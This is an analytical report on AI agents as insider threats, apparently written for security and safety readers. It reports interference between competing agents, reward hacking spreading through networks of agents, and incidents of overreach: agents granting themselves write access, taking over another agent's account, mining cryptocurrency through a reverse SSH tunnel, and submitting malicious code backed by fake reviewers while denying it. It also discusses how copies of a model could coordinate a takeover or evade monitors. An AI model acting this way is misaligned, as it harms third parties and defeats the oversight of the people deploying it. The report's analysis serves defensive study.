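Kanchi tested whether agents would interfere with each other's work with no outsider involved. Two copies of the same model each prepared a software release on a shared build system. Each could cancel any job, but its written instructions made it responsible only for its own release. Kanchi varied whether the agents' scores depended on beating each other, whether a list of possible actions included cancelling the other's job, and whether the list stated what the agent would gain by cancelling it.

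With all three conditions present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When the list left out the other agent's jobs, none interfered in 624 runs, even though the tool for interfering still worked. These models used an opportunity they were shown but didn't look for one themselves. OpenAI's test agents did look for opportunities, so a company can't count on agents overlooking them.

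Kanchi's scoring rule rewarded interference, so the result shows how the models respond to a bad incentive, not that they have hidden goals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs between them, though Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested. The reasons they gave were mostly about harm and fairness to the other agent, and much less often about the limits of their assignment. A model that reasons this way might still exceed its assignment if it saw no victim.

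Kanchi also tried enforcing the assignments in a second simulation, where two agents handled security incidents and competed for the same help. In 15 of 40 runs without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5's interference made the other agent miss a deadline it could have met. Software that refused any action on another agent's incident reduced this to zero. But some agents exaggerated the severity of their own incident to move ahead in the queue. In one run, a second model that was checking each action approved such a change because it affected only the agent's own incident, and the other agent missed its deadline as a result.

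## One AI model holding access in many organisations

Kanchi's competing agents were copies of one model on a single build system. Copies of a popular model also work for many unrelated companies and hold credentials at each one. The companies grant this access themselves, so the model doesn't have to break into them one at a time, as an intruder would.

Companies have long depended on the same operating systems and databases, so a flaw in one of those products exposes every company that uses it. A shared AI model adds a further risk because an agent chooses its actions, whereas a database does what its program specifies. Copies of a model have the same weights, so they tend to act the same way in the same situation. If training has left a model inclined to hide its mistakes, or has given it a goal its developer didn't intend, every customer's copy will have that inclination or goal too.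 The resulting behaviour may differ because the agents have different instructions and permissions. A coding agent might conceal a failed test, while a security agent running on the same model might close an alert it has mishandled.

Each customer sees only its own copies of the model. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model does something seriously wrong in one session in a million, and that 5,000 companies each run 10,000 sessions a year. About 50 of these events would happen every year, but each company would have only a 1 percent chance of seeing one in a given year, and a company that did would probably treat it as a one-off. The developer is better placed to notice a pattern, but only if it can examine its customers' sessions or the customers report what happened.

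### Two precedents for scale

CrowdStrike regularly sends its security software new rules for spotting attacks. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew it after 78 minutes, and Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage* reported that the crashes grounded flights and disrupted banks and hospitals. So small a share of machines could cause this much disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

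CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the software, where one expected 21 values and the other supplied 20. The mismatch dated from February and got through several layers of testing because no rule had yet needed the 21st value. The first rule to need it crashed the computer. A model could likewise behave well in testing and for months afterwards, then fail everywhere when a rare condition occurred.

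The outage is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a model acted on purpose. Meyers (2024), a CrowdStrike executive, told Congress that it was not a cyberattack. A crash is obvious, and the fault didn't adapt when engineers began repairing it. By 29 July, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. The company now sends new rules to a small group of machines first and widens the release in stages. A staged release should catch a fault that appears at once, but a misaligned model could wait to act until every customer had the model.

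In August 2025, a human attacker stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chatbot owned by Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites and often connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections. The Record's *Salesloft* reports that the attacker had access to one of Salesloft's GitHub accounts from March to June, later got into Drift's cloud environment and stole the tokens. A Google analyst told The Record that there were at least 700 victims. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attacker copied customers' data between about 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to other systems.

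Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed from its logs how the attacker logged in on 12 August, returned several times to study the system, and on 17 August copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. The attacker then deleted the copying job to hide the theft. Salesloft cancelled its customers' Drift tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not know its own data was affected until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August. Cloudflare later found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen text.

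The theft shows that one supplier can hold working credentials for hundreds of organisations, and that those organisations may take days to notice the credentials being misused. It also shows the value of narrow permissions, since the attacker never reached Cloudflare's own infrastructure. But Drift's AI took no part in the theft. One attacker held all the stolen tokens and could use them under one plan, whereas a copy of a model at one company normally can't see or use another company's credentials. Together, the copies may have access to just as many organisations, but they would have to coordinate to use that access in the same way.

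### The arithmetic of shared failure

Even copies that never communicate can undermine a safeguard if one of them checks another's work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a dangerous change with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The second term comes from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each reviewer's variance is p(1 − p), and the covariance is the probability that both miss, minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance, and rearranging gives the formula.

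If each reviewer misses 1 percent of dangerous changes and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 0.5 percent of dangerous changes get past both, roughly 50 times as many as would get past two independent reviewers.

| Correlation | Chance that both miss | Multiple of the independent figure | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 | 99% |
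| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50 | about 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 0% |

Correlation between two reviewers' errors multiplies the chance that both miss a dangerous change, and the multiplier is larger when each reviewer rarely misses one. If each misses as many as 10 percent of dangerous changes, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint miss only 5.5 times as likely as it would be if their errors were independent.

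When one copy of a model reviews code that another copy wrote, it may miss a mistake for the same reason the first copy made it. For honest mistakes, the correlation is probably well below 1, because the reviewer sees the code fresh and is told to look for faults. For sabotage, it could be close to 1, because if the first copy plants a backdoor to serve a goal both copies share, the second has a reason to approve it. A company that measured the correlation on ordinary bugs could therefore get a reassuringly low figure that doesn't apply to a misaligned model.

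*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats failures among agents that share one model as almost perfectly correlated, so it gives a firm no credit for spreading its risk across many such agents. This is a cautious assumption for planning, but the measurements so far are more mixed.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Most studies compare different models, which helps show what a company would gain by getting its reviewer from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.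 The 60 percent figure can't be used as r because it covers only the questions that both models got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, all nine graders favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

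*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. The correlations between their errors in code review are probably lower, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction, and some of the forecasting answers may have been in the models' training data.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap among models checking agents' work. Leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared on average only 16.1 percent of their errors on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Even so, their errors may be far from independent. If the coding figure is the number of errors two models share as a percentage of all errors either makes, and both err equally often, each model also makes about a third of the other's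 errors.

Some pairs of models are less likely to fail together than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how much space was saved by compressing two models' answers together. It then compared the models' mistakes on ten sets of unrelated questions. After allowing for chance, shared failure was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar, though still above zero.

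*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the choice of reviewer using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer, not a different one. Song also couldn't verify the records of the same-model reviews.

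### Cheating that spreads between copies

Copies of a model may also respond in the same way to what they see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. An agent could accept the failure, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to fit the test, which its instructions prohibited. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

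Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Neighbours could behave alike for other reasons, but Vaid's experiments that changed only the record an agent saw also suggest that exposure is a cause. The share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent where they posted warnings.

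In another experiment, a reviewer running on the same model rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Copies of a model can evidently judge the same act differently when they have different jobs. This is encouraging for same-model review, although these cheats were probably easy to recognise. Cheating still spread despite the rejections, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

The habit didn't always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Good dispositions can also be shared. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

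### How concentrated the access is

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that critical functions depend on a few cloud and model providers, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of how much privileged access each model holds. Market share would be a poor substitute because it doesn't reflect what each model is allowed to do, and because even a small share of machines can cause serious disruption, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

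Products from different vendors may still run on the same model. SentinelOne's security agent, for example, uses the same models as many coding agents. Some large customers do spread their risk across suppliers, as the Pentagon now does for its classified work.

Using several suppliers helps less if their models are alike. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of seven models in 64 trading scenarios. More capable models behaved more alike, while having the same supplier made no significant difference. That sample is small, however, and Kim and colleagues found that having the same supplier did matter in their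 comparison of hundreds of models.

Companies can also run open-weight models on their own servers. Each company then decides when to update, so a faulty new version doesn't reach everyone at once. But many companies may download the same weights, and adapting a model doesn't necessarily change the mistakes it makes. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Also, if someone discovers a dangerous fault in an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it from every company.

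A company may reasonably want to use the best model for every job. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt some of the usual objections to relying on a single algorithm, but conclude that using several brings better information, provided the single algorithm is no better than the alternatives.

A model that misses more dangerous changes can still be the better second reviewer if its misses are less correlated with the first reviewer's. Suppose the first reviewer misses 1 percent of dangerous changes. Adding another copy with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, leaves about 0.5 percent uncaught. Adding a different model that misses 5 percent, with a correlation of 0.1, leaves about 0.27 percent. If the miss rates are p and q and the correlation is r, the probability that both reviewers miss a change is pq plus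 r times the square root of p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

### What copies would need to act together

A fault shared by copies of a model can do harm in many companies without the copies coordinating. In a takeover, the copies would probably have to act at about the same time, because people who caught one would start investigating the others.

The simplest way for copies of a model in different companies to coordinate is through a shared trigger. They could all respond to the same date or news report without exchanging a message. Ross and colleagues saw similar behaviour arise unplanned in a simulated market. They gave every AI trader the same false commentary claiming that a stock was overvalued. Many traders reacted in the same way, without needing to communicate, and sold when they should have bought. In markets where all the traders were AI, the average pricing error reached five to seven times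 its baseline. An outsider who planted instructions on a widely read website might trigger a similar shared reaction in agents with privileged access.

Copies could also communicate through a shared channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a package store as a message board. Those agents all worked inside one company, whereas agents at different companies would need write access to a place they could all reach, such as a public code repository. Vaid points out that any shared repository, record or memory can carry one agent's violation to the others. But messages leave evidence, and defenders who found the channel could read them and shut it down.

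Copies that separately reasoned their way to the same decision would be harder to detect. Each might work out which moment the others would find most obvious and act then. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that agents built on similar models may arrive at similar strategies without collaborating. Timing a joint action is more difficult, however, because the copies may be doing different tasks, such as repairing a website or sorting security alerts. Their outputs also vary partly at random, and many start each session with no memory of the last. None could confirm that the others had reached the same conclusion or had the access to act on it.

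Having many copies also increases the risk of exposure. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a shared plan, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will reveal it, which would cast suspicion on all the others. The developer could then withdraw the model from all customers, much as Salesloft cancelled its customers' tokens in a single day. But customers would lose the agents that run their servers and watch for attacks, so the developer might hesitate to act on one ambiguous report.

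## What human insiders have done with legitimate access

Companies and governments dealt with trusted administrators who turned against them long before they had AI agents. An insider is a person or AI system that can cause harm by using its legitimate access. Some human insiders ended up in court, so there are public accounts of their access, what they did with it and how hard the damage was to repair.

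### Six cases

Five of the six cases below involve employees or contractors. Vitek Boden's case is borderline. He had worked for the firm that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment in Maroochy Shire, Australia. After he left the firm and the local council turned him down for a job, he used a laptop and a radio to send commands to the council's pumping stations. He had no permission to do this, but he knew the system and had equipment that worked with it.

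| Case | Access | Damage | Discovery | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitek Boden, Maroochy sewage system, 2000 | Knowledge and radio equipment from a former job | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways | Police caught him after about two months of unexplained faults | The attacks ended with his arrest, but the spills needed cleaning up |
| Terry Childs, San Francisco's city network, 2008 | Administrative control that nobody else had | The city couldn't administer its own network, though it kept running | At once, when he refused to hand over the passwords | About 12 days |
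| Edward Snowden, National Security Agency (NSA), 2013 | A system administrator's access to classified files | About 1.5 million documents taken, by a congressional committee's count | Nearly a year after the mass downloads began | Impossible for documents already published |
| Sudhish Ramesh, Cisco, 2018 | A cloud key that still worked five months after he resigned | 456 virtual machines deleted and more than 16,000 accounts shut down | At once, as an outage | Up to two weeks |
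| Davis Lu, Eaton, 2019 | A software developer's access to company servers | Crashes, then thousands of users locked out | The lockout came about five weeks after the first known sabotage | Unclear |
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, US government databases, 2025 | A network connection their employer had not cut off | About 96 databases deleted | Agents searched Sohaib's home 22 days later | Unclear |

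As far as the public record shows, none of these people needed an unknown software flaw. Ramesh had worked on the team that ran Cisco's Webex Teams service and used his old Amazon Web Services key to delete its machines, according to ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack*. The deletion cost Cisco about $1.4 million in staff time and more than $1 million in refunds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco's Network*.

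The Akhters didn't know all the commands they needed, but an AI agent that administers databases would. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), they asked an AI tool for help, and three minutes after the first deletion Muneeb asked it how to clear the database logs.

Snowden is a partial exception. He started with a great deal of access and may have used it to get more, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that he had obtained colleagues' credentials by misleading them, which he denies.

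### Cutting off access

Ramesh, like Muneeb Akhter, acted after his employer should have cut off his access. Legally, both men's access had ended, and prosecutors charged each with unauthorised access. But their credentials still worked, so neither had to break in.

Opexus, which supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies, fired the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter on 18 February 2025, just after learning that both had been in prison for cyberfraud, according to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026). Opexus had disabled Sohaib's account by about 4:50 p.m. but missed Muneeb's. Muneeb began deleting databases at 4:56 and had deleted about 96 by 5:52, including a Department of Homeland Security production database. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United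 States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, and a jury later convicted Sohaib.

Eaton, a power management company, set off the worst of an employee's sabotage when it cut off his access. The employee, Lu, had lost some of his responsibilities and system access in a 2018 reorganisation. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers by endlessly creating new threads, which are tasks a program runs at the same time. He had also written a "kill switch" that checked whether his account was still active in the company's directory. The switch locked out all users when the company put him on leave and told him to return his laptop, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*.

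A coding agent could plant the same kind of switch. Cancelling a suspect agent's credentials is still the right response, but a company should be ready to restore its systems from clean copies in case the cancellation triggers such a switch.

Childs came closest to the persistence after discovery described in takeover scenarios. In July 2008 he refused to give his managers the passwords to San Francisco's fibre-optic network, and police arrested him within days. Restarting some of the equipment without the passwords risked erasing its settings, so the city couldn't readily take back control even with him in jail. He gave the passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, about 12 days after first refusing.

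The harm in these cases was serious but mostly local. Cisco's customers lost a service for up to two weeks, and San Francisco's network kept working. Snowden's disclosures had effects in many countries, but they gave him no control over the NSA. Each person had access to one organisation, and none of them tried to turn it into lasting power over anyone else. The cases show that access can replace a good deal of hacking skill when the aim is to do damage, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can replace the other things a takeover requires.

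### Insiders nobody has caught

Victims or investigators identified everyone in the table, which is to be expected of a list drawn from court cases and official reports. These cases were also unusually visible, because deleted databases and overflowing sewage attract attention. Copying a file is harder to notice because the original stays in place. Snowden took documents for months without the NSA stopping him, and the public learned his name because he gave it to journalists.

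Some insiders stay hidden far longer. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official whom Pistillo and colleagues list among their examples, spied for Moscow on and off for about two decades. Others may never have been found. An AI preparing for a takeover would have more reason to behave like Hanssen than like the Akhters, so cases that victims noticed quickly are a poor guide to how soon such an AI would be noticed.

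Surveys cover more incidents but define insiders broadly. The Ponemon Institute's 2025 report on the cost of insider risks attributes about 55 percent of incidents to careless employees, 25 percent to malicious ones, and 20 percent to outsiders who stole an insider's credentials. Only about a quarter resemble what Lu or the Akhters did. Organisations took an average of 81 days to contain an incident.

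DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the report. Every organisation studied had had at least one incident, so the report can't show how often a typical organisation has one or what share of employees ever turn against their employer.

Even a reliable rate for people would be a poor guide to AI agents. Suppose one employee in 10,000 sabotages their employer in a given year. A company with 10,000 staff should expect about one saboteur a year, and its chance of having five or more is under half a percent. Now suppose the company runs 10,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that training left the model inclined to sabotage. The expected number of saboteurs is again one, but the company will almost certainly have none, and otherwise it could have 10,000. Employers can learn from occasional human cases, but with a single model they might see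 none until they had a very large problem.

### Applying personnel security to AI

Personnel security is the practice of reducing the risk from people an organisation trusts. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, consider how much of it could apply to AI. Paul Martin used to head the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer researches generative AI at the Alan Turing Institute. For them, a human insider is someone trusted who "betrays trust" through conduct that could cause harm, and they say the same definition covers AI if it refers to an "entity" instead of a person.

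The paper divides protective measures into those an organisation takes before trusting someone, those it takes afterwards, and foundations such as governance and workplace culture. According to the paper, many established practices have little evidence behind them even for people. A measure that seems to carry over to AI may therefore not have worked well for people either.

Companies can partly apply employee **vetting** to AI agents. Martin and Mercer compare a model card, in which a developer describes a model and its test results, to a CV. They suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep something like a criminal record for AI systems. A company can learn more from test results than from a CV, unless the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

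Vetting helps only if someone does it properly. Both Akhters pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced their punishment in *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*. Opexus later hired Muneeb in 2023 and Sohaib in 2024. A company that gives an agent administrator access without reading the developer's published test results makes the same mistake.

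Vetting also can't detect a change that happens later. Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders became harmful after they joined, as Lu did after almost 12 years. An AI system may have harmful tendencies from the start because of its training, so testing before deployment matters more for AI systems than for people. But a system can also change in use. Its instructions may gradually change as well-meaning developers edit them, or an outsider may insert new ones. An update can replace the model but keep its credentials, so each new version needs testing as if it were a new employee.

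Probation, which Martin and Mercer don't discuss, reveals hidden intentions as poorly in people as it does in agents. Lu would have passed any probation period an employer could reasonably set.

**Separation of duties** means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. It works because a dishonest employee has to find a willing partner, and anyone they approach might report them. It protects less when the two people share loyalties. Prosecutors say Sohaib Akhter passed on a password belonging to a member of the public weeks before the deletions, and the brothers were together during them. A rule requiring one twin to approve the other's commands would have been almost useless. Two copies of one AI model may be at least as alike as the twins. Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check each other's work, which should help, though models from different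 companies still share some errors. A human approver is a more independent check if they read the request.

**Monitoring** carries over best to AI agents. Employers already use software that detects unusual staff behaviour or large data transfers, and it can monitor an agent's account too. A company can also record everything an agent does on its systems, because the agent has no private life outside work. The Akhters gave investigators an unusual amount of evidence by leaving a Teams recording running while they worked. Companies can routinely get similar evidence from an agent's written reasoning, if the agent writes down what it is really planning.

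But monitoring has to be fast enough for someone to intervene. Staff at Opexus had almost an hour in which they might have stopped Muneeb, whereas the coding agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds. For deletions like these, a delay before they take effect is more useful than an alarm.

Martin and Mercer think AI insiders might be harder to detect than human ones, because they work faster, can analyse more information and may have learned about every known insider case in training. Earlier the same year, they wrote more confidently in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that AI insiders "will be harder to find". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because METR found that agents in early 2026 were clumsy at hiding, even though they had presumably learned about many spies in training.

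### Where people and agents differ

Personnel security relies on employees being afraid of getting caught. The threat of prison didn't deter the people in the table, including the Akhters, who had already served time, but it probably deters many others, who therefore don't appear there. An agent can't go to prison, so Martin and Mercer aim their version of deterrence at outsiders who might tamper with an AI system. This does nothing about a system that is misaligned without tampering. If an agent did care about being shut down, the threat of shutdown might teach it to hide its actions.

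A human insider can also be in only one place at a time. Boden's attacks stopped when police arrested him, and Snowden had to leave the country before the first stories appeared. An AI agent is in some ways easier to stop, since a company can switch it off without a warrant or a trial. But that works only if the company controls every computer the agent is running on, and an agent with access to its own weights and enough hardware could copy itself before it is shut down.

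AI agents are faster than human insiders mainly at preparing an attack. Ramesh deleted 456 machines by running a script, so a human insider can also do damage at the speed of software. But people first have to learn how the systems work and search for useful credentials, usually while doing their normal jobs. An agent can read a company's entire code and documentation in hours, doesn't get tired, and can divide the search among many copies. A company may therefore have far less time between an agent's first suspicious act and its most harmful one.

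Martin and Mercer name one difference that favours defenders: AI systems have little ability to act directly on physical objects, though robots are narrowing this gap. Boden's case suggests that a body matters less than it might appear, because he spilled the sewage by sending radio commands to the equipment. An agent connected to industrial controls could do the same, though most language-model agents don't have such a connection yet.

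### Is an agent a tool or an employee?

Some people object that comparing AI agents to human insiders is misleading because an agent is a tool, with no loyalty to betray or grievance to act on. Treating it as an employee could lead managers to look for resentment instead of badly set permissions. It could also let them blame "the AI" for decisions that people made, such as leaving a master key in a file. Amazon treated its coding agent Kiro as a tool when it blamed the Cost Explorer interruption on user error and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

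Martin and Mercer take part of this objection seriously. They warn against attributing human characteristics to AI, and argue that a language model that misleads someone doesn't show deceitful intent, because it lacks human self-awareness. But they reply that two things can behave in comparable ways even if the causes are very different. A security team needs to know what an agent might do with its access, and can study that without settling whether the agent has intentions.

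This answers most of the objection, but Martin and Mercer don't always keep to it. They also count unwitting harm as insider activity, though "betrays trust" poorly describes an agent that deletes the wrong database by accident. They suggest that telling a model it is a happy employee who is loyal to its employer might make it more trustworthy, but they offer no evidence for this, and a company would be unwise to rely on it.

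Calling an agent a tool can also mislead, because people can usually predict what a tool will do from its design, while an agent chooses its own steps. Nobody at PocketOS asked the agent to search for another credential or delete anything, and nobody at OpenAI asked its test agents to attack Hugging Face. People who give an agent access therefore have to consider everything its permissions allow, as they would with an administrator, and they remain responsible for the access they grant. An employer that leaves a former engineer's key working for five months is partly to blame if the engineer misuses it, and so is a company whose agent misuses access that its job didn't require.

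## Whether agents misuse access they already hold

An agent with more access than its job requires makes a takeover more likely only if it would use that access against the people who deployed it. Agents have already done damage with their access, for several reasons. In an accident, the agent misunderstands its instructions or the effect of its action, as at PocketOS, where the agent wrongly guessed that a deletion would affect only a test system. In overreach, the agent tries to finish its assigned task in a way that its instructions or permissions rule out. An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody assigned, such as avoiding replacement.

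Takeover scenarios mostly involve an AI with a goal of its own. An agent that has made a mistake has no reason to resist when people step in, but an overreaching agent might resist if they are keeping it from finishing a task.

The damage alone rarely shows whether an agent misread an instruction or ignored it. A deleted database looks the same either way, so investigators have to work out what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. The agent's written reasoning helps, but it may not reflect what caused the action.

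### Nearly 700 reports from users

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to count such behaviour in ordinary use. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI, used words suggesting trouble, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model filtered out the clearly irrelevant posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that scored at least 5.

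These incidents are labelled "scheming-related", a broader category than scheming. Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned goals, but an incident could also count if an agent disobeyed openly. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

In several incidents, agents widened their own access. A Gemini agent with read-only access to a repository edited a workflow file to give itself write permission. Another, restricted to planning, reportedly started a second agent that could change code. After an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. These incidents look like overreach, though each report comes from a social media post.

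In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which didn't explicitly call for such an attack.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. Agents may have become more inclined to misbehave, but the count could also have risen because developers released several new agent products during those months, or because users became better at posting evidence.

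The count relies on what people chose to post publicly. Users can fake screenshots, X attracts programmers and AI enthusiasts, and many employees can't share what happens at work. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so the count can't give a rate. On a sample of 52 posts, Claude's scores matched the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers matched each other, but Claude models also appear in some of the incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. They also concede that incompetence could explain the most harmful ones, such as deleted databases, just as well as scheming.

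### An agent in training that mined cryptocurrency

Developers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported a case themselves. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the training of ROME, an AI agent built mainly for programming. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured network, but the violations recurred across separate runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

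The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that can let an outside computer control a machine while bypassing the filters on incoming traffic. It had also diverted graphics chips from training to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The ROME incident is hard to classify. Mining cryptocurrency is an odd thing to do by accident, and it isn't a shortcut to finishing a programming task. But *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. Its account of the incident offers no evidence that the agent had a use for the money, quotes none of the agent's reasoning, and doesn't say how many episodes there were.

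The case does show an agent in training making unapproved use of computing power that the researchers had already provided. The researchers found out because the firewall was separate from the training system and kept its own records.

### The UK testing incident

*Incident Report* (2026), from Britain's AISI, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It has found no evidence that any of them caused harm.

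In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub and found an open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with the exercise (AISI technical report, excerpted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). The agent proposed a change containing malicious code and created a second account that posed as an independent reviewer to vouch for the change. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names.

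Another GitHub user warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then added a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A human maintainer refused to approve the change. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

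The test conditions made this much easier. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no system for monitoring the runs live. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in this setting. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

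The 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs. That share, about a fifth, isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model overreaches, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused its accounts and files. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and all of them came from one exercise under unusual conditions.

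The agents had internet access and never tried to break out of their sandbox, but they had no permissions on the project they attacked. Mythos 5 therefore had to deceive a maintainer into approving the change, and it failed. An agent with permission to merge its own changes wouldn't have needed that approval.

AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In its reasoning, the agent explicitly considered whether its surroundings were real.

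Incidents during Anthropic's testing offer some evidence on this question. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an exercise connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

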